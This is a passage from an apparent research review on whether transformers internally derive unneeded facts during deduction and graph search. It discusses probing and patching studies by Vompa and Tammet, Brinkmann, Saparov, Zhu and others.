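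The graph separates problems by size but does not separate needed from unneeded statements, so a model could score fairly high without deriving any unneeded facts. The running example has the fact A, the rules A→B, B→C, A→D, D→E and F→C, and the query C. Of its 12 statement tokens, eight are A, B or C, three are D or E, and one is F. A model that marked only A, B and C as provable would get 8 provable tokens right and miss 3, for an F1 of 16/19, or 0.84. Stated facts also raise the score, because they count as provable even though the model doesn't have to derive them.

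A model could score close to 1 only if it also marked most of the unneeded facts. This requirement is stricter because half of the evaluation problems have unprovable queries, and so have no needed facts. But a rise in the pooled score could come from needed facts, unneeded facts or both, so it does not establish that the models derive facts exhaustively.

Scoring D and E separately, with C as the query in one run and E in another, would help settle whether the models use the query to choose what to derive.

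### Rules with one condition and rules with three

Vompa and Tammet also made a narrower measurement that reveals more about the algorithm. They tested an 8-layer model, trained on rules with one to three conditions, on problems in which every rule had one condition and on problems in which every rule had three. This time they applied the probe only at the query and looked for the layer at which confidence in the correct answer settled. They judged this by the 25th percentile of confidence, which three quarters of the problems reach or exceed.

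With one-condition rules, the answer settled after about log₂(depth) layers, rounded up, but with three-condition rules it settled only when the layer number reached the depth.

| Depth of the problem | Layer with one-condition rules | Layer with three-condition rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |

The one-condition pattern suggests that the model joins rules, since the number of steps a joined rule covers can double with each layer. The three-condition pattern fits forward chaining, which advances one step per layer. Joining is also much harder with three conditions per rule, because a joined rule can then have nine conditions.

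Accuracy in models with fewer layers points the same way. These are the results on random problems of depth 5, for models with 256-dimensional states:

| Layers | One-condition rules | Three-condition rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 60% |
| 4 | 92% | 65% |
| 8 | 98% | 90% |

Four layers are too few for five rounds of forward chaining but enough to join five one-condition rules. The 4-layer models were also the only ones that improved significantly with wider states. Their accuracy on three-condition problems rose from 63% to 72% as the width increased from 128 to 512. Vompa and Tammet expected greater width to help models that have to join rules, because longer joined rules take up more of the state.

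Joining does not fully explain the one-condition results, though. Two layers of joining cover at most four steps, so a 2-layer model should do worse at depths 5 and 6, but its accuracy was between 84% and 86% at every depth from 2 to 6. The model probably relied heavily on cues mostly unrelated to the chain's length, and such cues could also make an 8-layer model settle early.

A variant that applies a single layer eight times gives another reason for caution. On random problems of depth 6, its answers settled before the sixth pass, which Vompa and Tammet interpret as a sign of shortcuts. On layered problems, they settled at the sixth pass or later, as expected from forward chaining. Yet Vompa and Tammet consider joining especially plausible on layered problems, because most dependencies there run in one direction from level to level.

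The range of depths is also too small to distinguish doubling from a two-way search, in which a model chains forward from the facts and backward from the query at the same time and answers when the two searches meet. A two-way search would take half the depth in layers, rounded up. Doubling would take log₂ of the depth, rounded up, which is the same number at every depth from 2 to 6. The predictions first differ at depth 7, where doubling needs three layers and a two-way search needs four.

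Transformers also do not always find the faster method when each step has a single condition. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained models to follow chains of two to four links without writing the steps. The number of layers required grew linearly with the number of links, and the training data required grew exponentially.

### Why intermediate facts are decodable at all

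Vompa and Tammet point out that neither algorithm accounts for all their results. If each round of forward chaining takes one layer, about six layers should be enough for problems of depth 6. But on layered problems with up to 30 statements, only models with at least 48 layers consistently came within one percentage point of written reasoning when they answered directly.

Joining rules could explain why so much computation is necessary, because the number of possible joined rules grows quickly, but it would not explain why the computation has to take place in additional layers. Giving the 8-layer model more attention heads and wider states raised its accuracy on these problems to 93.0% at most, while doubling the number of layers raised it to 96.6%. Joining also doesn't explain why intermediate facts like B become easier to decode with the probe as models get deeper, since joined rules can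 skip those facts.

They suggest that a model need not learn a single algorithm and may do something between forward chaining and joining rules. A mixture is plausible because the same weights produced both the early and the late settling. The model may join one-condition rules where it can and chain forward through the rest. Training on rules with one to three conditions would reward both abilities.

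Part of the puzzle may also come from combining different measurements. The early settling occurred at the query in an 8-layer model, on problems whose rules each had one condition. The rising F1 score covers every token in models of various depths, on layered problems whose rules each had one to three conditions. A model could join rules in the first case and chain forward in the second, so the two results need not conflict.

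Intermediate facts can be decodable even if the model joins rules. A model that has formed A→C still has the original rule A→B, and it can apply both rules to A. B and C would then become decodable at the same layer, whereas forward chaining would make B decodable first. In longer chains, joining would make facts decodable in batches rather than one step at a time. Plotting the probe's score by layer for statements at each depth would show which pattern occurs.

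The models in the scaling tests may have needed so many layers partly because they had attention layers but no multilayer perceptrons. Without perceptrons, a single round of deduction may take more than one layer. The models lacked them because adding perceptrons had brought no systematic benefit in earlier comparisons. But in the variant that repeats one layer eight times, perceptrons raised accuracy on layered problems from 85.9% to 95.9%, close to the 96.6% of a model with 16 separate attention layers.

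Vompa and Tammet describe their conclusions as interpretations of empirical evidence. Their probe can decode whether a statement is provable, but this does not show that the model uses that information to reach its answer. They are wary of testing whether it does with more flexible, nonlinear methods, citing work by Sutter and colleagues in which such methods could match any network to any algorithm, even when the network could not do the task.

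### The influence of the written derivations

Training on written derivations, called trace supervision, may have produced much of what the probe found, because the forward-chaining derivations in the training data contain unneeded facts. At each step, the program that writes them scans the rules from left to right and applies the first one that yields a new fact. If A→D and D→E come first in the running example, the derivation of C is D, E, B, C. Half of the training problems have unprovable queries, and the derivations for these include every unneeded fact.

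The math models' training data contained no unneeded steps, but Vompa and Tammet's models had to write such steps in much of their training. Even if the internal states of these models do mark every provable statement, this would not be evidence that transformers derive unneeded facts without being trained to.

A model writing a derivation could find one applicable rule at a time, using the facts it has already written to find the next, so derivations do not force it to mark everything in advance. But the derivations and the direct answers depend on the same problem states, so the model can also use whatever helps it find applicable rules for a derivation when it answers directly. Vompa and Tammet intended this effect and describe the corrective objective as pushing direct prediction toward forward chaining.

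Without forward-chaining derivations in training, the 8-layer model's accuracy on direct answers fell from 85.7% to 65.6% on layered problems and from 98.4% to 83.3% on random ones. Adding layers no longer helped. On layered problems, a 16-layer model scored 53.9% and a 32-layer model 61.6%, where guessing would score about 50%. All the deeper models that answered almost perfectly had therefore trained on these derivations, so there is no equally accurate model trained without them for comparison.

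Two other studies disagree about how much written derivations help. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) also trained small transformers from scratch on multi-step deduction, and found that models that did not write intermediate steps tended to memorize or exploit biases in the data. Sinha, Pal and colleagues (NeurIPS 2020) found that models not trained to write proofs generalized better to problems with longer proofs. They took this as a sign that these models had efficient internal strategies that are harder to interpret. If so, training a model to write proofs may change which algorithm it learns as well as how well it performs.

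Sinha and colleagues also compared proof orders. Models generalized better with backward-chaining proofs, although forward-chaining proofs were easier for them to generate. As a similar control for the probing results, a researcher could train three versions of Vompa and Tammet's model, one on their forward-chaining derivations, one on backward-chaining derivations, and one on derivations that contain only needed facts. If D and E were decodable in all three when the query was C, the content of the derivations probably would not explain the result. If they were decodable only in the first, the model probably learned from the training derivations to derive them.

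## Searching a graph from every node or back from the goal

When every rule has one condition, finding a proof is equivalent to searching a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows called edges. Each node stands for a statement and each edge for a rule, so a path from a stated fact to the query is a proof of the query.

Saparov and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the task is to prove that Alice can shiver, given that she is a mammal. If Alice is a mammal, she is warm-blooded and has fur. If she is warm-blooded, she can shiver, and if she has fur, she sheds. The proof goes from "mammal" through "warm-blooded" to "can shiver", so it doesn't need "has fur" or "sheds". The researchers trained small transformers both on graphs and on equivalent sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and training went similarly on both.

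"Sheds" is provable because it is reachable from the start. It is also reachable from "has fur", but that is only a dependency between the two nodes. A model could work out many such dependencies among off-path nodes without marking any of those nodes as provable.

### Climbing from the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues give their six-layer model the edges of a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node with no children, and the model has to write the path to it from the root. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. In one published example, two branches lead down from the root, node 9:

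- 9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
- 9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2

The goal is 11, so the model has to go to 1 first, not 7. A search from the root could follow the branch through 7 to its end without reaching 11. A search from the goal has only one path to follow, because every node in a tree has at most one parent.

The model searches backward from the goal. Its first layer copies each parent's identity to its child's position and copies the goal to the last position, where the model predicts the next node. In each later layer, attention at the last position finds the edge leading into the node the search has reached and copies that edge's parent to the last position. The five remaining layers let the model climb five edges, from node 11 to 10, 12, 6, 0 and 15.

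Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a form of patching that swaps in states that should be interchangeable if the account is right. If attention in layer 3 only writes the node two edges above the goal, its output should work equally well in any other tree that has the same node there. When they made such swaps for each layer, the model kept almost all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. For longer paths, the account still fitted the first four layers, but swapping the outputs of the last two made the model confidently wrong, so those two layers must do something else when the goal is far away.

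### Pieces of path computed before the goal

Five steps up from node 11 reach only node 15, which is three edges below node 1. The model covers longer distances by climbing from several nodes at once. It does this at tokens that carry no information the model still needs there, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. Some are commas, and others are parent tokens whose identity the first layer has already copied elsewhere.

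To illustrate how the parts of the search could combine, suppose that one register token in the example starts from node 6 and another from node 13.

| After layer | Last position | Register starting from 6 | Register starting from 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 13 | 9 |

The first two pieces overlap at 6, and the other two at 13. If the last two layers copy both register pieces to the last position, the model has a connected route from 11 up to 1 and can choose correctly.

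The model has a causal mask, so a register token can take the goal into account only if it comes at or after the goal in the prompt. In the published examples, seven of the eight register tokens come before the goal, at positions 36 to 44 in the researchers' numbering. The eighth is at position 45, where the goal is.

The starting nodes also depend little on the problem. Across 1,000 trees, each register position tended to start from the same node label. Position 36, for instance, usually started from node 6, unless that node was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the prompt. The model climbs from child to parent, as in backward chaining, but the query does not determine where it starts.

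Some of this work must therefore go unused. If the goal in the example were 2 instead of 11, the states before position 45 would be the same. They would still contain any piece between 13 and 6, although the path to 2 runs down the other branch.

The patching results support this. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the register tokens' states after layer 4 with states from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, a minimal effect at five and a significant effect beyond that. In a tree with one near leaf and one distant leaf, the mask makes the states before the goal identical whichever leaf is the goal, so a piece that the model uses for the distant leaf is also present when the goal is the near one. The lack of effect on short paths would not show by itself whether the model had computed the pieces. The patching experiment is close to the test proposed earlier, in which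 a researcher patches a stored result and then asks a question that requires it.

The stored results are dependencies, however. Every node in these trees is reachable from the root, so whether a node is provable never varies. A register that holds the piece from 13 to 6 records that 13 leads to 6, which is in effect a joined rule. A linear probe recovered the expected pieces after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. The researchers inferred what each register should hold from the model's attention patterns, so the score shows that the nodes the model attended to can be read from the registers, but not how much of the tree the registers cover together.

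Brinkmann and colleagues also analyzed only prompts that list edges from the leaves up to the root, although the training prompts listed them in random order. Their preliminary observations suggest that the model uses similar mechanisms for other orders, but with different register tokens.

### Children off the route

The last two layers also search one step forward from the current node. A probe for the current node's children at the last position had an F1 score of 0.00 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. Another probe identified which of the children were leaves, with a final score of 0.96.

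The root of the example tree has children 1 and 7. A backward search from 11 never reaches 7, so the fact that 7 is a child of the root is unneeded, yet the model computes it after receiving the query. The score of 0.98 does not separate children on the route from those off it, but it is too high for the state to hold only the child on the route. That would require fewer than about 4% of the current nodes to have two children, and random binary trees branch much more often than that.

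The model uses this information to guess the next step when climbing is not enough. Attention in the last two layers covers every edge except those that leave the current node. Each of these edges raises the score of its parent node as a possible next step and lowers the score of its child. For node 10 in the example, these effects roughly cancel because it is both a parent and a child. The scores of leaves such as 2 only fall. Attention skips the edges from 9 that would have lowered the scores of nodes 1 and 7, so both scores only rise and this method does not favor either node. It works better farther down, where each node has a single child.

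Finding a node's children takes only one rule, so it is the shortest possible derivation of an unneeded fact. Still, this means that even a model that mainly uses backward chaining can hold facts that are off the route at the position where it answers.

### Merging paths at every node

Saparov and colleagues claim more broadly that, in their models, the state at each node's token comes to hold the set of all nodes reachable from that node. Their graphs have up to 41 nodes, a node can have several parents, and the model has to output only the next node on a path to the goal. There is no causal mask, so every position can attend to the goal from the first layer.

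What the models learned depended heavily on the training graphs. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is rarely more than a step or two away, and a model trained on them failed when the goal was farther away. Saparov and colleagues therefore generated graphs in which the model had to search up to 20 steps ahead and simple shortcuts did not work. A six-layer model trained on these was almost always right.

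They propose that each layer merges sets. If the state at node 1 records that 3 is reachable, and the state at 3 records that 5 is reachable, a layer can add 5 to the set at node 1. Each merge can at most double the size of a set, as with the joining of rules described earlier. The model could also store the nodes that lead to each node instead of the nodes reachable from it.

#### How the researchers reconstructed the computation

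They looked for these merges one input at a time:

1. They ran the model and recorded its states, attention weights and output.
2. In the last layer, they set each attention weight at the final token to zero, then to a large value. If either change lowered the score of the model's answer enough, they marked the weight as important.
3. They did the same in earlier layers, and also marked weights that affected the important ones in the last layer.
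4. To find out what each important weight depended on, they replaced node labels in the input with unused ones or erased the information about a token's position, and checked whether the match between the two tokens changed.
5. They then worked upward from the first layer, tracking which labels and positions each state could contain, and discarded any operation with no explainable route to the output.

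Path merging counts as explaining an input if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carries information from that node's token to the final token. Saparov and colleagues analyzed 2,000 inputs, 100 for each search distance, and report that path merging explains almost all inputs in the trained models. Their method did not find path merging in an untrained model.

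#### What this shows about the other nodes

The result gives little direct evidence about nodes off the path, because an input can count as explained even if the model never builds a set for any of them. The method would also tend to miss such sets, since it starts from weights that affect the answer and discards operations that don't lead to it. If the state at "has fur" recorded that "sheds" is reachable, but the answer didn't depend on this, the reconstruction would leave it out. The idea that the model searches from every node at once is therefore a hypothesis that fits the evidence, and the researchers present it as one when they describe the algorithm.

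There is an indirect argument that models derive paths the question does not need. To cover eight edges in three layers, a model has to join two four-edge segments in the third layer. Both must exist by then, including the one that starts where the other ends. The model usually can't tell in advance which node that will be, so it has to build segments from many nodes, some of which will turn out to be off the path from start to goal. Brinkmann and colleagues' register tokens do this on a small scale. But a model without a causal mask could use the start and the goal to favor some nodes, and Saparov and colleagues included copying from nodes reachable from either one in their explanation.

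Even the sets at nodes on the path may be incomplete. The researchers call a merge maximal if it combines the largest sets available at that layer, and many of the merges they found were not maximal. They point out that the model has more layers than the distances in its training data require, so it does not need to double every time. A model trained on distances of up to 12 steps also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

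If the hypothesis is right, these models compute more than exhaustive derivation requires. In a chain of five nodes, forward chaining from the first node derives four facts. Storing the set of reachable nodes at every position would record ten pairs, six of which don't involve the first node. Probing for these sets at off-path nodes, using the same graph with different goals, would test whether the model computes them and whether that depends on the goal.

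### Holding many nodes in one vector

Models that reason in vectors come closer to exhaustive derivation. A model that writes its reasoning has to choose one token at each step. The Coconut method (Hao et al., 2024) instead feeds the model's final state back in as its next input. This vector, called a continuous thought, can represent several nodes at once.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can use continuous thoughts to find which of two candidate nodes is reachable from a root. In their construction, thought k is

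tₖ = (1/√|Vₖ|) · Σ uᵥ

where Vₖ is the set of nodes reachable within k steps, |Vₖ| is its size, uᵥ is the vector for node v, and the sum runs over all nodes in the set. The first layer copies both ends of each edge to one token. In the second, the current thought attends to every edge that leaves a node already in the mixture, and adds the node at the other end.

In the Alice example, the starting vector holds only "mammal". The first thought adds "warm-blooded" and "has fur", and the second adds "can shiver" and "sheds". This is forward chaining with one round per thought, and it derives both unneeded facts. The candidates come before the thoughts in the prompt, so the model could use them to narrow the search, but the construction doesn't use them until the final answer.

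Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on problems with about 23 nodes and 36 edges, in which the answer was three or four steps from the root. The model was almost always right when it used continuous thoughts, but was right about 75% of the time when it wrote out its steps or answered directly. A 12-layer model that wrote out its steps reached 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

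They took the inner product of each thought with every node's vector, which is higher when the thought contains more of that node. This requires no trained probe. For the nth thought, the frontier is the set of nodes exactly n steps from the root. The table averages the results of three training runs.

| Thought | Unreachable nodes | All reachable nodes | Frontier nodes | Frontier node on the correct route |
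|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.32 | 3.64 | 5.20 | 6.59 |
| 2 | −0.15 | 1.45 | 2.59 | 4.85 |
| 3 | −0.03 | 0.73 | 2.02 | 5.96 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0.60 | 2.23 | 9.35 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the thoughts hold the reachable nodes in parallel, with more weight on the frontier and most on the correct route. The averages support this less clearly for later thoughts, because the groups overlap. The frontier average and the average for all reachable nodes both include the node on the correct route.

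Suppose the frontier has three nodes, one of them on the correct route. The other two would average about 4.5 in the first thought, far above the unreachable nodes, but only about 0.05 in the third, because the correct node accounts for nearly the whole total. With five nodes on the frontier, the other four would still average about 1.0 in the third thought. How much off-route search remains by then therefore depends on the size of the frontier, which we can't tell from the averages.

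The model's attention narrows in a similar way. When it produced the first thought, edges from the root received an average attention score of 2.12, and those on the correct route received 2.54. By the fourth thought, the averages were 0.61 for all frontier edges and 2.23 for those on the correct route. The model seems to search broadly at first and then concentrate on the answer, although it could retain weak traces of the other nodes throughout.

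The model learned from a single correct path for each problem, so training did not explicitly reward the broad search. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version to predict a random frontier node at each step instead of the correct one. This version was about as accurate as the original and favored similar nodes, including those on the correct route.

### When training produces parallel search

A model trained on one correct path could still learn to hold several nodes because it often can't tell which of them is correct. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, worked out how this happens in a simplified version of the two-layer model. When the model produces a new thought, each node's weight becomes

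new weight = old weight + μ × (total weight of the nodes with an edge to it)

The number μ measures how strongly the model follows edges from nodes it has already reached. If μ is zero, no new nodes enter the mixture. If μ is very large, nodes with several incoming edges dominate the mixture, and the model may drop the correct route.

They proved that training on single correct paths makes μ grow and then level off, provided that the correct next node does not have the most incoming edges from nodes already reached. A moderate μ keeps several candidates at comparable weights. But rewarding the model for naming any reachable node makes μ grow without limit, so in theory, explicitly rewarding broad search may eventually undermine it. In practice, the version trained on random frontier nodes still searched broadly, so this problem need not appear in an ordinary training run.

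The experiment matched the prediction for single paths. The gap in attention between frontier edges and other edges rose for about 125 passes through the training data and then leveled off. The proof treats the first layer as already trained and uses a simpler form of attention.

A model that can identify the correct route in advance has no such reason to keep alternatives. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found this when they used Coconut to fine-tune four language models pretrained on ordinary text, with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered 93–100% of similar graph problems correctly, and removing the continuous thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The final answer dominated the model's state from the first thought onward, with no sign of a search moving outward. The models apparently found the answer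 while processing the prompt and then copied it from one thought to the next.

Small models trained from scratch did depend on their thoughts. A two-layer model answered 94.5% of problems correctly with them and 13.8% without them, while an eight-layer model answered 95.2% correctly with them and 53.0% without them. Only models trained from scratch showed signs of holding several possible next nodes at once. Widening the state improved their accuracy much more than adding layers did, as one would expect if each thought has to store many nodes.

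Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Soft Thinking, a method that gives an existing language model a weighted mixture of possible next tokens without further training. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, replacing a mixture with its most likely token barely changed the internal states. Their average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction. The mixtures contained few real alternatives. Their average entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread, was 0.18, while an even split between two tokens would give 0.69. When the weight was spread more evenly, it was often between prepositions or punctuation marks, not between lines of reasoning.

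Training a model on several correct routes may not help. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Suleymanzade and colleagues in which Coconut did not benefit from additional valid written solutions to the same problem. This doesn't rule out parallel search, since a model can learn it from one route per problem.

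### Parallel search and exhaustive search

A search is parallel if it follows several steps at once, and exhaustive if it visits every reachable node. A search can be one without the other. For example, a backward search from a query with two possible causes can check both causes in the same layer without ever visiting a branch that has no route to the query. A forward search can visit every reachable node while taking only one step at a time.

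Depth-first search is an example of the latter. It moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise goes back to the parent, until it finds the goal or runs out of nodes. If it starts from "mammal" and tries "has fur" first, it derives "sheds", goes back, and only then reaches "warm-blooded" and "can shiver". If no path leads to the goal, the search visits every node it can reach from the start.

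In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can learn to write out this search one node at a time. One attention head favors unvisited children and another favors the parent. Training makes the first head stronger, so the model goes back only when it has no unvisited child. They set the first layer by hand and trained the second on a single graph shape with shuffled labels. The model eventually chose valid moves in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs. Such a model can derive many unneeded facts, but it writes them in its output, so finding them doesn't require a probe.

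| | One step at a time | Many steps at once |
|---|---|---|
| Only nodes that could lead to the goal | backward search that tries one rule, then another | backward search that follows all rules together |
| Every node reachable from the start | depth-first search when the goal is unreachable | forward chaining in rounds, as in Zhu and colleagues' construction |

Brinkmann and colleagues' model does not fit neatly into any of these cells, because it computes some unneeded dependencies but not all of them. It climbs from several nodes in parallel, some of them unrelated to the goal, but it has only a limited number of register tokens and climbs a few edges from each.

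The number of layers a model needs is therefore evidence of how much it does in parallel, but not of whether it covers every branch. A model that finds an answer eight steps away after three layers must have built pieces of the path separately and then joined them, and it probably also built pieces that it never used.

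## What pretrained language models compute before and after the question

Most of the models described so far learned a single kind of problem from scratch. Pretrained language models learn from large amounts of ordinary text, and deduction is only one of many things they learn. Those discussed here also have a causal mask, so when the question comes last, nothing they derive before it can depend on the question.

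### Objects in seven boxes

Tang and colleagues tested whether such models keep track of a changing situation. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes, list up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects, and then ask about one box. In one example, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2. The operations then put a watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2 and move the apple to Box 1. If the question is about Box 1, the answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. It also follows that Box 2 now holds only the clock, a fact the question does not need.

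The researchers trained linear probes on the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model names the first object. In CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 Meta model for writing code, probes for whether an object is in the queried box reached nearly 0.9 accuracy, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing among the seven boxes and "not present". These scores count only objects that the prompt mentions. A third set of probes, used as a baseline, predicted with high accuracy whether the prompt mentions an object at all. The state at the last token therefore carries some information about objects in the other boxes, but little about which box each is in. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger Meta model, showed the same pattern.

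An accuracy of 0.9 is only slightly better than the roughly 85% a probe would get by always predicting "no", since only about one in seven of the mentioned objects is in the queried box. Recall, the share of the objects in the box that the probe finds, and precision, the share of the objects it reports that are in the box, are more informative. For the queried box, CodeLlama's recall was 63% and its precision 57%, so the model's state does contain the answer, but not very reliably.

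#### Looking at the earlier tokens

The last token's state would not reveal results stored at other tokens. The model could have worked out each box's contents while reading, stored them at the tokens describing the operations, and retrieved only the queried box's contents.

Tang and colleagues therefore also probed the box number in each operation. For example, at "Box 2" in the instruction to remove the jar, the probe should show that Box 2 now holds only the clock.

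| Model and position | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box number in an operation | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in the query | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| CodeLlama-13B, last token of the query | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The contents of a box are much harder to decode at the operations than at the last token, except in CodeLlama, where the accuracies are almost the same. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models do not update the boxes' contents while processing the operations, and gather the relevant information only after the query specifies a box.

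The researchers probed the operations only in the last layer, which leaves a gap in this test. Attention in each layer reads the states that the previous layer produced, so no later token can read the last layer's state at an operation. If the model stored a box's contents for later use, they would have to be in an earlier layer. Some of that information might persist to the last layer, but it could also fade. In CodeLlama, information about removed objects was clearest around layer 5.

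The models also often failed the task itself. In the probing format, which has no worked examples, CodeLlama listed the exact contents of a non-empty box in 2–29% of cases, depending on how many operations affected the box. Llama's accuracy was 26–56%, including empty boxes. A model that often gets the queried box wrong is unlikely to hold the correct contents of all seven. With two worked examples, Llama's accuracy rose to 91% for one operation and 57% for seven, so probing it in that format would be a fairer test of whether it tracks every box.

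#### Objects removed from the wrong box

The models' mistakes are separate evidence that they do not keep a reliable record of each box. Tang and colleagues found that when a prompt removes an object, the models mark the object itself as removed, whichever box it came from. Erasing this mark at the object's token in an early layer made CodeLlama name the object again. A similar mark was readable at the box number, but erasing it there did not have this effect.

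In the original prompts, every object is in only one place, so this shortcut gives the right answer. The researchers then wrote prompts in which the shortcut would fail. In one, Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, the pill in Box 0 is removed, and the model is asked about Box 3. CodeLlama wrongly left out the remaining pill in 56% of cases and Llama in 27%. A model that had recorded the contents of each box separately should not make this mistake.

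The failure rates were higher, at 84% and 49%, when the instruction was to remove a hat from Box 0 although the only hat was in Box 3. But that instruction makes no sense as written, and a reader might take it to mean the hat in Box 3. When the instructions were to remove an object and then put it in another box, CodeLlama omitted it from the new box in 62% of cases and Llama in only 1%.

The marks also show that the models do some work on unneeded branches before the query. The jar is already marked before the question about Box 1 appears. But the jar's removal is explicit in the prompt, so the mark records little more than a premise. To derive that Box 2 holds only the clock, the model would have to combine the mark with the original description. The marks did not accumulate from one operation to the next, so the models do not seem to keep a running list.

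#### All operations at once

A model could also apply the relevant operations only after the query, one by one in successive layers. The queried box's earlier contents would then be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. In the example, the contents of Box 1 would first read as only the peach, then as the peach and the watch in later layers, and finally as all three objects.

Probes at the last token did not show this order in either model. They decoded the earlier contents less accurately than the final ones, and at about the same layers. The models appear to collect the objects and the removal marks in parallel, so they may not compute even the intermediate states of the queried box.

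### A queried rule and an alternative one

The box problems require a model to follow changes. The problems in *A Implies B* instead give it two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and require it to apply the one the question asks about. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the 13 attention heads mentioned earlier fall into four groups.

| Task | Where the head is active | Main target of its attention |
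|---|---|---|
| find the queried rule | the letter in the question | the conclusion of that rule (over 85%) |
| pass the rule on | the colon before the answer | the letter in the question (about 50%) |
| look up the facts | the colon before the answer | the sentence with the relevant fact (about 60%) |
| choose the answer | the colon before the answer | the letter of the correct fact (about 80%) |

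The percentages are for one typical head in each group and leave out the attention it pays to the worked examples in the prompt.

The model goes from the question to the rule and then from the rule to the facts, an order that resembles backward selection. To check the first step, the researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged. They then patched in the swapped version's keys, the part of each state that attention heads use to select positions. The patch had the largest effect on the heads that find the queried rule, as expected if the altered keys direct them to the wrong rule.

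The 94% figure given earlier comes from a test of whether these heads are enough to produce the answer. The researchers ran the model on a question about C, but replaced the output of every head except the 13 with that head's output for a question about E. When they replaced the 13 as well, the model preferred the answer to the question about E as strongly as it normally prefers the right answer. The same thing happened when, among the 13, they replaced only the rule-finding heads.

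This test, like the search that found the heads, cannot detect anything the model derived while reading the premises, because the two prompts differ only in the question.

#### Whether the model derives the alternative conclusion

The experiments on these pretrained models do not measure whether a model derives E when the question is about C, and they may not even require it to derive C. The researchers studied the first token of the written proof, which names the fact the proof starts from. Given the rule "A or B implies C", the model has to determine which of A and B is true, but it can write "A" without first deriving C.

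The problems would also have to change before a probe could be trained to detect E's truth value. In every problem that Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B had to solve, D is true, so E is too, and a probe can't be trained on a label that never changes. A researcher could vary D while asking about C, then test whether the states after the facts contain E's truth value and not just a copy of D's.

The worked examples in the prompt may lead the models to ignore the alternative rule. Each prompt includes four or six solved problems, and their proofs use only the needed facts. But a model can't work out from the examples which rule to ignore in the new problem until it reads the question, which comes after both rules.

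#### Choosing the next step of a longer proof

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied how models write multi-step proofs. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models, on problems with 8 to 18 facts and rules each. The models keep a written list of proven facts. At each step they choose one or more facts from the list and a rule to apply to them, then write the conclusion.

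The models' predictions were least certain when choosing a fact, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule. After these choices, their predictions of the conclusion were usually confident, since they can copy it from the rule. Most of the difficulty is therefore in judging readiness, meaning which steps are available and which should come next, rather than in computing the value.

Nguyen and colleagues used patching to find the heads responsible. Heads that read the facts and rules were mostly in earlier layers than those that make the choices. Switching off about 3% of all heads reduced the accuracy of the written steps to nearly zero. Switching off the same number at random reduced it much less. On two standard logic benchmarks, Phi-4's accuracy fell to 44.6% with two possible answers and 29.2% with three, no better than guessing.

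The researchers switched these heads off both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote the proof, so the collapse does not show at which stage the heads matter. Their patching measures changes in the next written token. If the model had internally derived the conclusions of several applicable rules, the experiment would mainly reveal the one it selected. The examples in the prompt also teach the models to search breadth-first from the facts, which can produce unneeded steps, but these appear in the written proof. The study is therefore better evidence of how models select written steps than of whether they silently derive unneeded facts.

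### Arithmetic with a superfluous equation

Keito Kudo and colleagues probed for the value of an unneeded quantity, which the logic studies did not do. A typical problem in their set reads "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?". The answer requires B, which is 5, but not C, which is 9. The prompt includes three solved problems. The model writes out its reasoning, starting by repeating the equations for A and B, and never writes C. The researchers trained a linear probe for every token and layer to read each variable's value.

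Kudo, Aoki and colleagues published two versions of the study with opposite conclusions. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024) concluded that models solve simple subproblems before they start writing. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026) concluded that models work out the values while writing. The table gives the best accuracy of any probe on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model.

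| Variable | Before writing, 2024 version | Before writing, 2026 version | While writing, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (needed) | 99.2% | 47.7% | 100% |
| C (unneeded) | 99.1% | 43.7% | 23.7% |
| A (the answer) | 46.0% | 17.2% | 100% |

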